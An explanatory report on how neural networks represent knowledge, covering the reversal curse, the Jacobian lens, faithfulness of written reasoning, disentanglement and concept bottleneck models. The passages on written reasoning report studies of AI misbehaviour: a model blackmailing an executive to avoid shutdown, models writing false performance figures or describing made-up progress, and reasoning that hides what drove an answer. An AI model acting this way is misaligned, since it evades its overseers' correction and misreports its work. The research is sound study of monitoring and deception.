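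Kumar and colleagues say that the evolved network "knows" the skull is symmetric. In this report's terms, that knowledge is mostly tacit. One of Picbreeder's unit functions gives the same output for x and −x, so anything computed from it alone is the same on both sides of the image.

The experiment shows that two networks with the same output can have very different internal representations. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) similarly argues that representations can be equivalent on observed data but differ under intervention, as the two skulls do when a weight changes.

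It is weaker evidence that gradient descent causes the problem. An earlier study cited by Kumar and colleagues used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce given pictures, and the resulting networks were much larger than the originals. Training towards a chosen picture may therefore matter more than the training algorithm. The task also did not require the trained network to learn symmetry, because the network received the right colour for every point and never had to generalise.

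### How far does this carry over to large models?

A large language model trains on many examples of the same regularities, which may favour a single shared mechanism. Kumar and colleagues accept this possibility but doubt it would help at the frontiers of knowledge, where data are scarce.

Their own evidence from large models is behavioural. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. These examples are suggestive, but each rests on about three attempts, and a model with one mechanism for adding thumbs might still fail if it were bad at drawing apes' hands. GPT-4 no longer made the counting mistake, which might mean that its separate counting mechanisms had merged or just that it had more of them.

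Studies that look inside networks are more relevant. Kumar and colleagues cite work showing that language models often do arithmetic with a collection of rules that each cover a limited range, and that the Othello network updates its representation of the board in a similarly piecemeal way. One of its rules applies only when B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4. So a network can have a unified representation of the board but compute it in a fractured way, which would help to explain why the Othello network does so well on linear probes and so poorly on other tests.

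*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) proposes that transformers have an inductive bias away from fracture and towards representing independent parts of the world in separate groups of directions, even when a less separated arrangement would be more accurate.

Gradient descent can also produce more regular representations with help from a second network. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the activations of the first, and penalised the first for activations that were hard to compress. This made the internal representations of picture-drawing networks visibly more regular. They also tried the method on a small transformer learning division modulo 97, arithmetic in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. In a typical run without the second network, the transformer fitted its training examples within 1,000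 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. Adding the second network reduced the typical number of steps needed to solve new examples about twelvefold, not counting the work of training the second network. Both tasks are far smaller in scale than a language model, so how fractured large models are remains an open question.

### What a network has learned shapes what it learns next

Pretrained weights are innate with respect to the next task, so they are part of the network's inductive bias on it. How much they help depends partly on whether they represent the relevant information explicitly. If a network already represents force explicitly, it can learn to output force by fitting one weighted sum, which takes relatively few examples. If the information is only implicit, the network has to learn the remaining computation during fine-tuning, and many wrong formulas will fit a small set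 of examples.

Internò and colleagues compared methods and showed that how the network learns the new task also matters. It makes little sense to ask what inductive bias a pretrained network has without specifying how it will be trained next.

The skull's ancestry shows the same process over many generations. Symmetry appeared by chance between the 20th and 36th rounds of breeding, long before any picture looked like a skull. Each later picture started from a network that already treated left and right alike, so its symmetry was innate as well as tacit, although the lineage had acquired it through people's choices. The gradient-trained copy started from random weights and learned only the finished picture.

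## Can a language model report what it represents?

Psychologists usually call a person's knowledge explicit if the person can state it. Most English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", but few can state the rule for ordering adjectives, so their knowledge of the rule is implicit. By this criterion, people's knowledge of the briefly flashed word in Dienes and Perner's example is also implicit.

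A network may be unable to report information that a linear probe reads from it perfectly, because the probe is the researcher's tool and not part of the network. Language models train on many descriptions of how people think, so they can give a plausible account of their own workings whether or not it is true. A statement counts as a report only if it depends on the state it describes, and the best check is to change the state and see whether the statement changes too.

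A language model might be able to report knowledge stored in its weights or content in its activations. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and people often take this text as a report of how the model reached its answer.

### Facts that a model can recall in only one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that language models often can't do this. The researchers invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", wrote 30 paraphrases of each, and further trained GPT-3 on them. Each test fact appeared in only one order.

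| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

When a model was trained on sentences that put a name before a description and was then asked for the name given the description, it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. Including other facts in both orders in its training data didn't help. But a model can easily reverse a fact in its prompt, so it is capable of the inference but doesn't make it from facts stored in its weights.

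GPT-4 showed a similar gap when asked about real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. This result is more tentative because Berglund and colleagues didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text. They suspect that the text seldom put the parent first.

A fair test of whether a model can reverse a fact has to invert the relation correctly. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) represents the original fact as A R B and the reversed one as B R⁻¹ A. If R is "is the mother of", then R⁻¹ is "is the child of". Swapping the names without changing the relation would produce a false statement, and a model that accepted it would be making a different mistake from failing to infer the reversed fact.

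Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more text doesn't solve the problem. A few facts come up constantly but most come up rarely, so many facts appear in only one order even in trillions of words. Their remedy was to train on each text backwards as well as forwards, keeping names intact. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proposes another remedy for ordinary left-to-right models.

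Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, asked what changes inside a network when a remedy works. They compared ordinary training with two alternatives. In one, a network fills in missing words using the text on both sides. In the other, a left-to-right model reads a sentence with gaps and then predicts the complete sentence.

| Facts | Ordinary training | Filling in from both sides | Left-to-right, after a version with gaps |
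|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | near 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Comparisons of nonsense creatures | near 0% | 60.2% | 16.7% |
| Fictional celebrities | near 0% | 86.4% | 45.0% |

Both alternatives failed completely when the gaps never covered the name that the reversed question asks for. The networks therefore seem to have learned the reverse direction only because training made them predict it. Their activations when recalling a fact forwards were also far from those when recalling it backwards, and linear probes found no consistent step from one to the other. This suggests that the networks store each fact as two separate entries instead of one that they can look up from either end, though a non-linear link between the entries is still possible.

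The largest network in these experiments had about four billion weights, and larger models may do better. A model that reasons in writing could also sometimes avoid the problem by listing candidates and checking each one in the direction it learned. That would improve its answers without changing how its weights store the fact.

### Facts that no training document states

Models can also state things that their training text only implies. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 statements of the distance or direction between one of five unnamed places and a known city, such as the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed places, and the researchers added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorised figures.

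A language model was trained on documents that gave the distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". After training, the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris, though no document had said so, and could name the country it was in and a food people eat there. It did this without writing out any reasoning and without seeing the distances again. In other experiments, models trained on the results of single coin tosses could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of numbers could write down the function that connected them.

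Putting up to 200 of the examples in the prompt worked less well than training on them. This suggests that the model works out the city during training, because it would struggle to do so from remembered examples while answering a question. The reversal result went the other way, since the model could make that inference only when the fact was in the prompt.

The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, and it did worse than GPT-4 on every task where both were tested. Still, the experiments show that a model may be able to state a fact even if every explicit statement of it is removed from the training text.

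Some models can describe habits they acquired in training. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which models trained on examples of insecure code later produced the statement "The code I write is insecure". The training changed both the habit and the description, as we would expect if the description were a report. This doesn't show that such a model can describe what it is doing at a particular moment.

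### The Jacobian lens

Researchers at Anthropic looked for content in a model's activations that it could report, even if it isn't about to. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It works as follows:

1. Take the activations of one layer at one position in a text, and calculate how a very small change to them would affect the last layer, both at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the grid of numbers that gives these effects.
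2. Average the Jacobians over many positions in 1,000 prompts.
3. To read a new activation from that layer, multiply it by the average Jacobian. This estimates its typical effect on the last layer.
4. Apply the model's own output weights to the result, which gives a score for every word, and list the highest.

In symbols,

J = average of ∂h_last(t′) / ∂h(t), over all prompts and positions with t′ ≥ t,

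scores = U · norm(J h),

where h is the activation, U is the output weights and norm is the model's usual rescaling before its output.

The averaging separates what an activation generally disposes the model to say from its effect in one text. Suppose that, out of 1,000 prompts, a change in one direction raises the score for "eight" by 2 in a prompt about spiders' legs and has no effect in the others. Its average effect is 0.002. A change in another direction that raises the score for "spider" by 0.5 in every prompt has an average effect of 0.5, so the lens associates that direction with "spider" much more strongly than it associates the first with "eight".

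An older method, the logit lens, skips the Jacobian and applies the output weights directly to earlier layers. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) compared it with the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word from layer 22 to layer 24. This is only one prompt, but it shows the J-lens works on a model Anthropic didn't make.

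Each word in the vocabulary gets a direction v in every layer. There are more words than dimensions, so almost any activation could be a sum of these directions if the sum were long enough. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only short sums,

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ,

in which no c is negative and k is usually at most 25. The J-space is the set of all such sums. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest one, and it typically accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in a layer's activations. Unlike a sparse autoencoder's features, J-lens directions come already labelled with words.

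### Does the model report what is in the J-space?

In one experiment, researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" was at the top of the J-lens list. When they replaced the "Soccer" direction with an equally strong "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby".

This result is by itself expected, since the lens picks out directions by their effect on words. A better test is whether the rest of the model's representation of a sport could also control the answer. The researchers estimated each concept's full representation from the model's activations on prompts about it, then split it into its J-space component and the remainder. The J-space component made up only 6–7% of the variance. In the same analysis of facts that need an unspoken intermediate step, it typically made up 10–15%.

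| What the researchers exchanged | New concept among the top five answers | Answer to a two-step question changed as predicted |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

Most of a concept's representation therefore has little direct influence on what the model says about the concept. A linear probe may be able to read the concept from this part of the representation, so information can be explicit by the linear criterion even if the model can't report it.

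The researchers also tested whether the model could report content they had injected. They told it that they might inject a thought and asked what the thought was about. While it read the question, they added the direction for a word such as "lightning". The model named the injected word in most trials. When they injected no thought and began the model's answer with a claim to have detected one, its most likely word was "elephant", which was already in the J-lens list while the model read the question. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the model can name what is in its J-space than that it can detect tampering. In a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey that required both abilities, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded only about 20% of the time.

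The model has some control over this content. When the researchers told it to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" appeared in the J-lens list. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 during the same task, "nine" appeared and then, in later layers, "seven". When they told it to ignore a topic, the topic appeared less often than when they told it to think about the topic, but more often than when they didn't mention the topic.

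### Silent reasoning and routine work

A model has to identify the animal to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", but it doesn't have to name it. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers of Sonnet 4.5, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

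The "spider" direction might have worked only because it already partly encoded the answer, "8". To check this, the researchers swapped the answers directly. This took effect about 17% of the network's depth later than swapping the animals, so the model seems to use the animal before it has the answer.

A model can also use the same content for different purposes. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across a wider range of concepts, such exchanges worked in only 76 of 192 cases, or 101 at double strength. They worked well for countries and poorly for number words.

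What doesn't depend on the J-space is just as informative. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and exchanged "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Usual response | After the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether a French sentence interrupts it | Yes | Yes |

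"Spanish" was in the J-lens list during all four tasks, but only the first two used it. The other two must have relied on information about the language in some other form. The result was much the same for all eight passages tested.

In another case, Sonnet 4.5 broke lines at a regular width, which requires keeping track of how many characters it has written. No numbers appeared in the J-lens list while it did this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared, and replacing the representations of numbers in the forties with those in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement had no effect on where the model broke its lines. The model can use the line length without having it in a reportable form, much as English speakers can order adjectives without being able to state the rule. Unlike most speakers, though, the model can produce the reportable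 form when asked.

Finally, the researchers suppressed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, across a range of layers. They left alone the directions for words the model was about to write, so that they would disrupt its reasoning and not just its output. The model still wrote fluently, classified sentences, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, and it became worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating and writing sonnets.

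Suppression also made the model use flatter, more mechanical language to describe both its own experience and another person's feelings, so this result doesn't show that the model's original descriptions of itself reported anything inside it.

A training experiment gives further evidence that reportable content guides behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted transcripts of Haiku 4.5 at work, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. They then tested it, without interrupting it to ask for reflection, on 27 cases in which an AI agent had faked a software bug and had to summarise its progress. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Suppressing the J-lens directions for words like "honest" and "ethical" raised it to 0.22.

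### What the lens misses

The J-lens has a direction only for words and word fragments in the model's vocabulary. It shows "prompt injection" (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model) as two separate words, and it may miss concepts that have no short name. It also gives only a list of words, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear without any indication of how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues add that they can't make sense of some lists, and that they don't know whether the early layers lack reportable content or the lens fails to detect it.

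The average Jacobian is an approximation, because an activation's effect depends on the text and isn't exactly linear. The researchers also can't predict which tasks will use the J-space. This matters for safety monitoring, because a harmful habit could become as automatic as breaking lines and never appear in the list.

The paper's title comes from global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. It holds that specialised parts of the brain do most of their work unconsciously, and that we become conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that the other parts can read. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, regard the J-space as a close functional parallel to this workspace, because the same content is available for report, reasoning and flexible use. They also see early signs of self-monitoring, such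 as the word "damn" appearing in the J-space after the model fails to suppress a thought.

They also stress the differences. A transformer has no dedicated workspace cells, no loops to keep a thought active within a single pass, no body, and no lasting memory of its conversations. Dehaene and Naccache helped develop the workspace theory and suggested experiments to Anthropic while the paper was still changing, so their commentary isn't an independent test. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and their results on report and reasoning don't depend on the answer.

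### Does written reasoning state the computation behind an answer?

People sometimes give false explanations of their own choices without realising it, and Dehaene and Naccache point to a similar case in a language model. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had got 95, the model incorrectly said that it had used the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

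That explanation came after the answer. Reasoning that a model writes beforehand could be more reliable, because the model can read and use it. Yanda Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer, to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, the reasoning left out part of what produced the answer.

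A model can follow such a hint without any intermediate steps, so it can easily leave the hint out of its written reasoning. Later in 2025, the evaluation organisation METR used hints that took complicated reasoning to exploit, and found that models almost always revealed them. The J-space experiments suggest why. Suppressing the J-space harmed Sonnet 4.5's performance on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the model writes down intermediate results that it would otherwise have to hold in its activations. If so, the text is part of the computation, though not necessarily all of it.

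They also found cases where the model's activations contained something that its text left out. During a test of Opus 4.5, another AI system gave it invented search results in which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The words "fake" and "injection" appeared in the J-space, but the model's reply didn't mention the suspicious results and described made-up research progress instead. In a test of Opus 4.6, "manipulation" appeared as the model wrote false performance figures into a file.

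Written reasoning can also be an accurate report. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. In 71% of runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. Suppressing J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" reduced this to 3%. The model also attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. The drop to 3% could reflect a change in wording alone, but the blackmail attempts show that the suppressed content had also been affecting the model's decisions.

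The less reasoning a model needs to write down, the less an observer can learn from its text. Opus 4.5 could already work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in a single pass without writing out any steps, while 21, 42 and 49 appeared in that order in the J-space. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability, roughly how well an observer can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

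## Should explicit structure be built in to make systems easier to understand?

Researchers who examine a finished network have to discover what its activations stand for. Engineers could avoid some of this work by giving certain parts of the network known meanings from the start. This would matter less if networks reliably separated the meaningful factors in their data, but a theorem shows that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee that they will.

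### Why data alone can't separate the factors

Suppose every picture in a collection shows one ball, and only the ball's position and brightness vary. A representation is disentangled if moving the ball changes one number in it and brightening the ball changes another. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for arbitrary data, no learner can be sure of finding such a representation without labels or a suitable inductive bias.

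The simplest case has two independent factors that each follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. On a graph with z₁ and z₂ as its axes, the pictures form a round cloud of points. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

The new coordinates u₁ and u₂ each have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which makes Gaussian factors like these independent. The cloud therefore looks the same as before. But each new coordinate mixes position with brightness. If the ball moves from z₁ = 1 to z₁ = 2 while z₂ stays at 0, both u₁ and u₂ rise from 0.71 to 1.41.

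Two programs could generate the pictures. One draws a random position and brightness. The other draws u₁ and u₂, then converts them to a position and a brightness. Both programs produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so a learner that receives only the pictures can't tell which pair of numbers generated them. A representation that separates one pair mixes the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data wouldn't help.

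The same problem arises when the factors don't follow bell curves. Suppose the two factors are spread evenly over a square. A learner could notice a simple rotation, because it would turn the square into a diamond. But one can instead stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate, and then undo the stretching. The points still fill the square evenly, but each coordinate now mixes both factors.

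Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this result covers arbitrary data, and real data may have structure that a learner can exploit. Locatello and colleagues tested existing methods in practice by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven collections of simple images. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. They also found no evidence that disentangled representations let a network learn later tasks from fewer examples.

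### Assumptions that remove the ambiguity

Recording when each picture was taken can rule out the rotation. Suppose position has a variance of 4 and brightness a variance of 1 in the first half of a recording, and the reverse in the second half. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ is then (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 in the first half and −1.5 in the second. These cancel over the whole recording, but a learner that looks for coordinates independent within each half will reject u₁ and u₂. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) proves a general result of this kind for extra information such as time or a signal's history. Its method trains a network to distinguish real pairs of data and extra information from pairs with the extra information shuffled.

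Other kinds of grouping can also help. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (2022) describes work that uses several views of the same object, and *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) groups recordings from the same physical system. Both approaches require knowing which examples belong together, which is a weak form of supervision.

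A different approach assumes that each factor influences only some of the measurements, in a suitable pattern. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) shows that a learner can then recover independent factors without any extra information. The assumption excludes mixtures like u₁, which affect everything that either position or brightness affects. *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity* (2023) cautions that this assumption has practical limits, while the methods that use extra information may need that information to take many different values.

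Even when these methods succeed, a person still has to work out which number represents brightness, unless labels also supply the names.

### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model uses labels to give its parts names. It has two stages,

c = g(x) and y = h(c),

where x is the input, c is a list of named concepts and y is the answer. In Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues' *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the main example is a model that looks for dots and streaks on a patch of skin, then uses them to predict whether it is a melanoma. A doctor can check whether the streaks are really there, correct the model if they aren't, and see how the prediction changes. The price is that somebody has to label the concepts in the training data as well as the answers.

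Few real datasets have good concept labels, so Skirzyński and colleagues created artificial ones. In one task, models sorted pictures of robots into two fictional types according to features such as the shape of their feet. The researchers measured accuracy before and after correcting every concept the model had got wrong:

| Model | Before corrections | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88% | no concepts to correct |
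| Bottleneck with the right concepts | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Bottleneck with concepts listed from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by another AI model | 71.9% | 53.6% |

With the right concepts, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 3 or 4 points, but corrections raised it by more than that. The third model failed because its list of concepts was incomplete. The robots had ten kinds of feet, some pointy and some flat, but the list had a separate concept for each of only six kinds, the ones in the training sample. For a robot with any other kind of foot, every foot concept was correctly marked "absent", so no correction could show whether the foot was pointy.

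A more flexible design, which represents each concept with a list of numbers, did encode the missing foot shape. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet read it with 99% accuracy, but a probe trained on robots with familiar feet was only 30% to 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The numbers encoded the shape in a form that the rest of the model hadn't learned to use.

### Units that carry more than their name

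The fourth model's predictions got worse when someone set its concept units to the correct values. This happened because of leakage, where a concept unit carries information beyond the concept it is named for. For example, a "streaks" unit might output 0.9 for melanomas with streaks and 0.7 for harmless spots with streaks. Both numbers mean "streaks present", but the second stage can use the difference to predict melanoma. When a doctor confirms the streaks by setting the unit to 1, that difference disappears.

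Skirzyński and colleagues tested for this by replacing each concept's value with the model's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. No answer changed, yet accuracy fell by about as much as it did after real corrections. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as

Λ = max(A_model − A_best, 0),

where A_model is the model's accuracy and A_best is the best accuracy anyone could achieve from the true concepts alone. If the true concepts allow 80% and the model scores 85%, at least 5 points must come from something else. A score of zero doesn't prove there is no leakage, because a model can use hidden information and still do badly.

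The obvious remedy for leakage is to let only rounded values through, a design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that eliminating leakage would make most of these models impractical, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. In identifying bird species from photographs with only 22 labelled concepts, a model without leakage scored 47.6%. A model with 500 extra unnamed units scored 73.3%, and its accuracy still improved when people supplied the correct concepts.

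This worked because the training included an extra penalty for wrong answers given when all the concepts were set to their true values. The penalty trains the model to respond to corrections while keeping other useful information elsewhere. To check that the model used concepts sensibly, Espinosa Zarlenga compared its five largest weights for each species with those of the model without leakage. On average, 4.3 of the five matched with the penalty and 2.0 without it. Two training runs of the model without leakage matched each other only slightly more often than 4.3 out of five.

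This is good evidence that corrections can be useful despite leakage. It is weaker evidence that the model is just as easy to understand, because 500 small weights can together matter more than five large ones. The unnamed units probably account for much of the 26-point difference in accuracy, and someone who reads only the 22 concepts learns nothing about what those units contribute.

### Thirty-three thousand concepts in a language model

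The largest recent test of the idea is Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion weights. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built it at the company Guide Labs. They first compiled more than 33,000 named concepts and trained a program to label over a trillion fragments of text with them. They then inserted a concept module just before the model's output, so that the score for each possible next word is an exact sum:

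score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

Training pushes the unnamed part to represent whatever the named concepts leave out. It also discourages the two parts from carrying the same information, and sometimes uses the true concept labels in place of the model's predictions to limit leakage.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the performance lost by adding concepts stayed roughly constant as computation grew. If independent tests confirm these results, they will remove one of the main objections to building in explicit concepts, which is that such concepts hold back larger models.

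It is less clear how much of the model's behaviour the named concepts explain. One of the measures that improved with scale was the concept module's share of a prediction,

(|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |R|),

where K, U and R are the contributions of the named concepts, the unnamed ones and the remainder. If K is 1, U is 9 and R is 0, the share is 100%, although the named concepts supply only a tenth of the prediction. A high score is therefore compatible with a model that relies mostly on concepts nobody has named.

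Changing a named concept can also have effects that its name doesn't suggest. When the researchers subtracted the direction for academic and commercial publishing from the output, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They solved this by lowering only the scores of words the concept favoured.

### Slots for objects and rules for decisions

Engineers can also build in the form of a representation without choosing what goes into it. Object slots are a fixed number of separate lists of numbers, each meant to represent one object. In slot attention, which Locatello and other colleagues introduced in 2020, the slots compete for parts of a picture. If s(i,j) measures how well patch i matches slot j, then slot j receives a share of

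e^(s(i,j)) / Σₖ e^(s(i,k))

of the patch, where the sum runs over all the slots. For example, a patch that scores 2 with one slot and 0 with another gives 88% of itself to the first. Each slot then updates itself using the patches it has won, and the process repeats a few times. The network learns by reconstructing the picture from its slots.

This builds in the assumption that a scene consists of separate things, but doesn't specify what those things are. A slot may end up with half an object, two objects or a patch of background, especially in photographs, where colour and texture are poor guides to where objects end. The theorem's problem also remains within a slot, which may hold everything about a ball and still mix its position with its brightness.

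A hybrid symbolic system goes further and combines a network with rules written by people. AlphaGo Zero, with its built-in rules and search, was partly a hybrid. Skirzyński and colleagues describe a newer kind called a typed decision model, in which a language model answers a fixed list of questions and a written rule turns the answers into a decision. For example, before an AI agent acts, the language model might answer whether the action deletes anything and whether the user has approved it. Anyone can read the rule, but it doesn't show how the language model arrives at its answers.

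The researchers' second task shows why splitting up a decision can help. Models had to judge whether completed Sudoku puzzles were valid. They could leave uncertain cases to a person, but had to get 99% of the others right. A puzzle is valid if each of its 27 rows, columns and blocks contains every digit once. An ordinary network could decide only 2.6% of the puzzles, while a concept bottleneck model with one concept for each row, column and block decided 79.8%. The comparison favours the bottleneck model, because there were only 1,000 puzzles and it received 27 extra labels for each. Still, built-in structure gave a large gain when data were scarce.

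The second stage of these models was learned, and it caused a problem that a written rule would have avoided. In three of the four designs tested, 38% to 49% of the puzzles left to a person stayed undecided even after the person had verified all 27 concepts. The written rule "valid if all 27 are correct" would have settled them all.

But a written rule can still give a wrong answer if the detectors that supply its inputs make mistakes. If each of the 27 detectors independently makes a mistake 1% of the time, at least one will be wrong on 24% of puzzles. If each makes a mistake 3% of the time, that rises to 56%.

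A rule can also give the right answer when its symbols have the wrong meanings. Suppose a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and the network learns only from whether the car should have stopped. The network could label every red light a pedestrian and every pedestrian a red light, and the car would still stop correctly. As with the rotated factors, the data don't determine which meaning is right, so the network also needs labels for the symbols themselves.

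### Forcing most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on computer code without choosing any concepts in advance. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each layer to zero, which left only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A unit with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other units, so the hope is that each concept will have its own unit.

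The researchers gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as they could without spoiling performance, fixing each removed unit at its average activation. The circuits that remained had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

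Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict a model's mistakes. To decide whether one list was inside another, the model averaged an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Two open brackets in 10 fragments of code give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would miss the inner list when the lists were long, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they use a similar method.

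Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, and they doubt that sparse models will ever match the most capable systems. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions. But the results seem to extend beyond circuits to individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, unlike the weights of ordinary models.

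A sparse model might be more useful for understanding an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained some sparse models together with "bridges" that translate between their activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the quotation-mark unit in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark in place of a double one. They describe this result as preliminary.

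### Building structure in or finding it afterwards

The alternative is to train a network without building in explicit structure, then study it with probes, sparse autoencoders or the Jacobian lens. Madsen and colleagues object that ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing ensures that the network will have the structure these methods look for. They blame this for the known weaknesses of probes and sparse autoencoders, and cite a 2026 study in which random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on some standard tests.

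*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for building interpretability into models, says that explanations made after the fact usually only approximate what the network does. It defines a model as interpretable by design if its understandable parts lie on the path to its output, so that changing them changes the answer.

These are good reasons to distrust untested explanations, but studying a finished network can still work. It revealed the Othello network's internal representation of the board, which nobody had designed. The survey accepts that interventions make such explanations more reliable. Its main objection is that many small findings are hard to combine into an account of a whole model.

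This work is still needed when concepts are built in. Steerling-8B's concept module contains about 4% of its weights. It can show that the concept "sports" raised a word's score, but not how the other 96% of the model identified the text as being about sports. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable.

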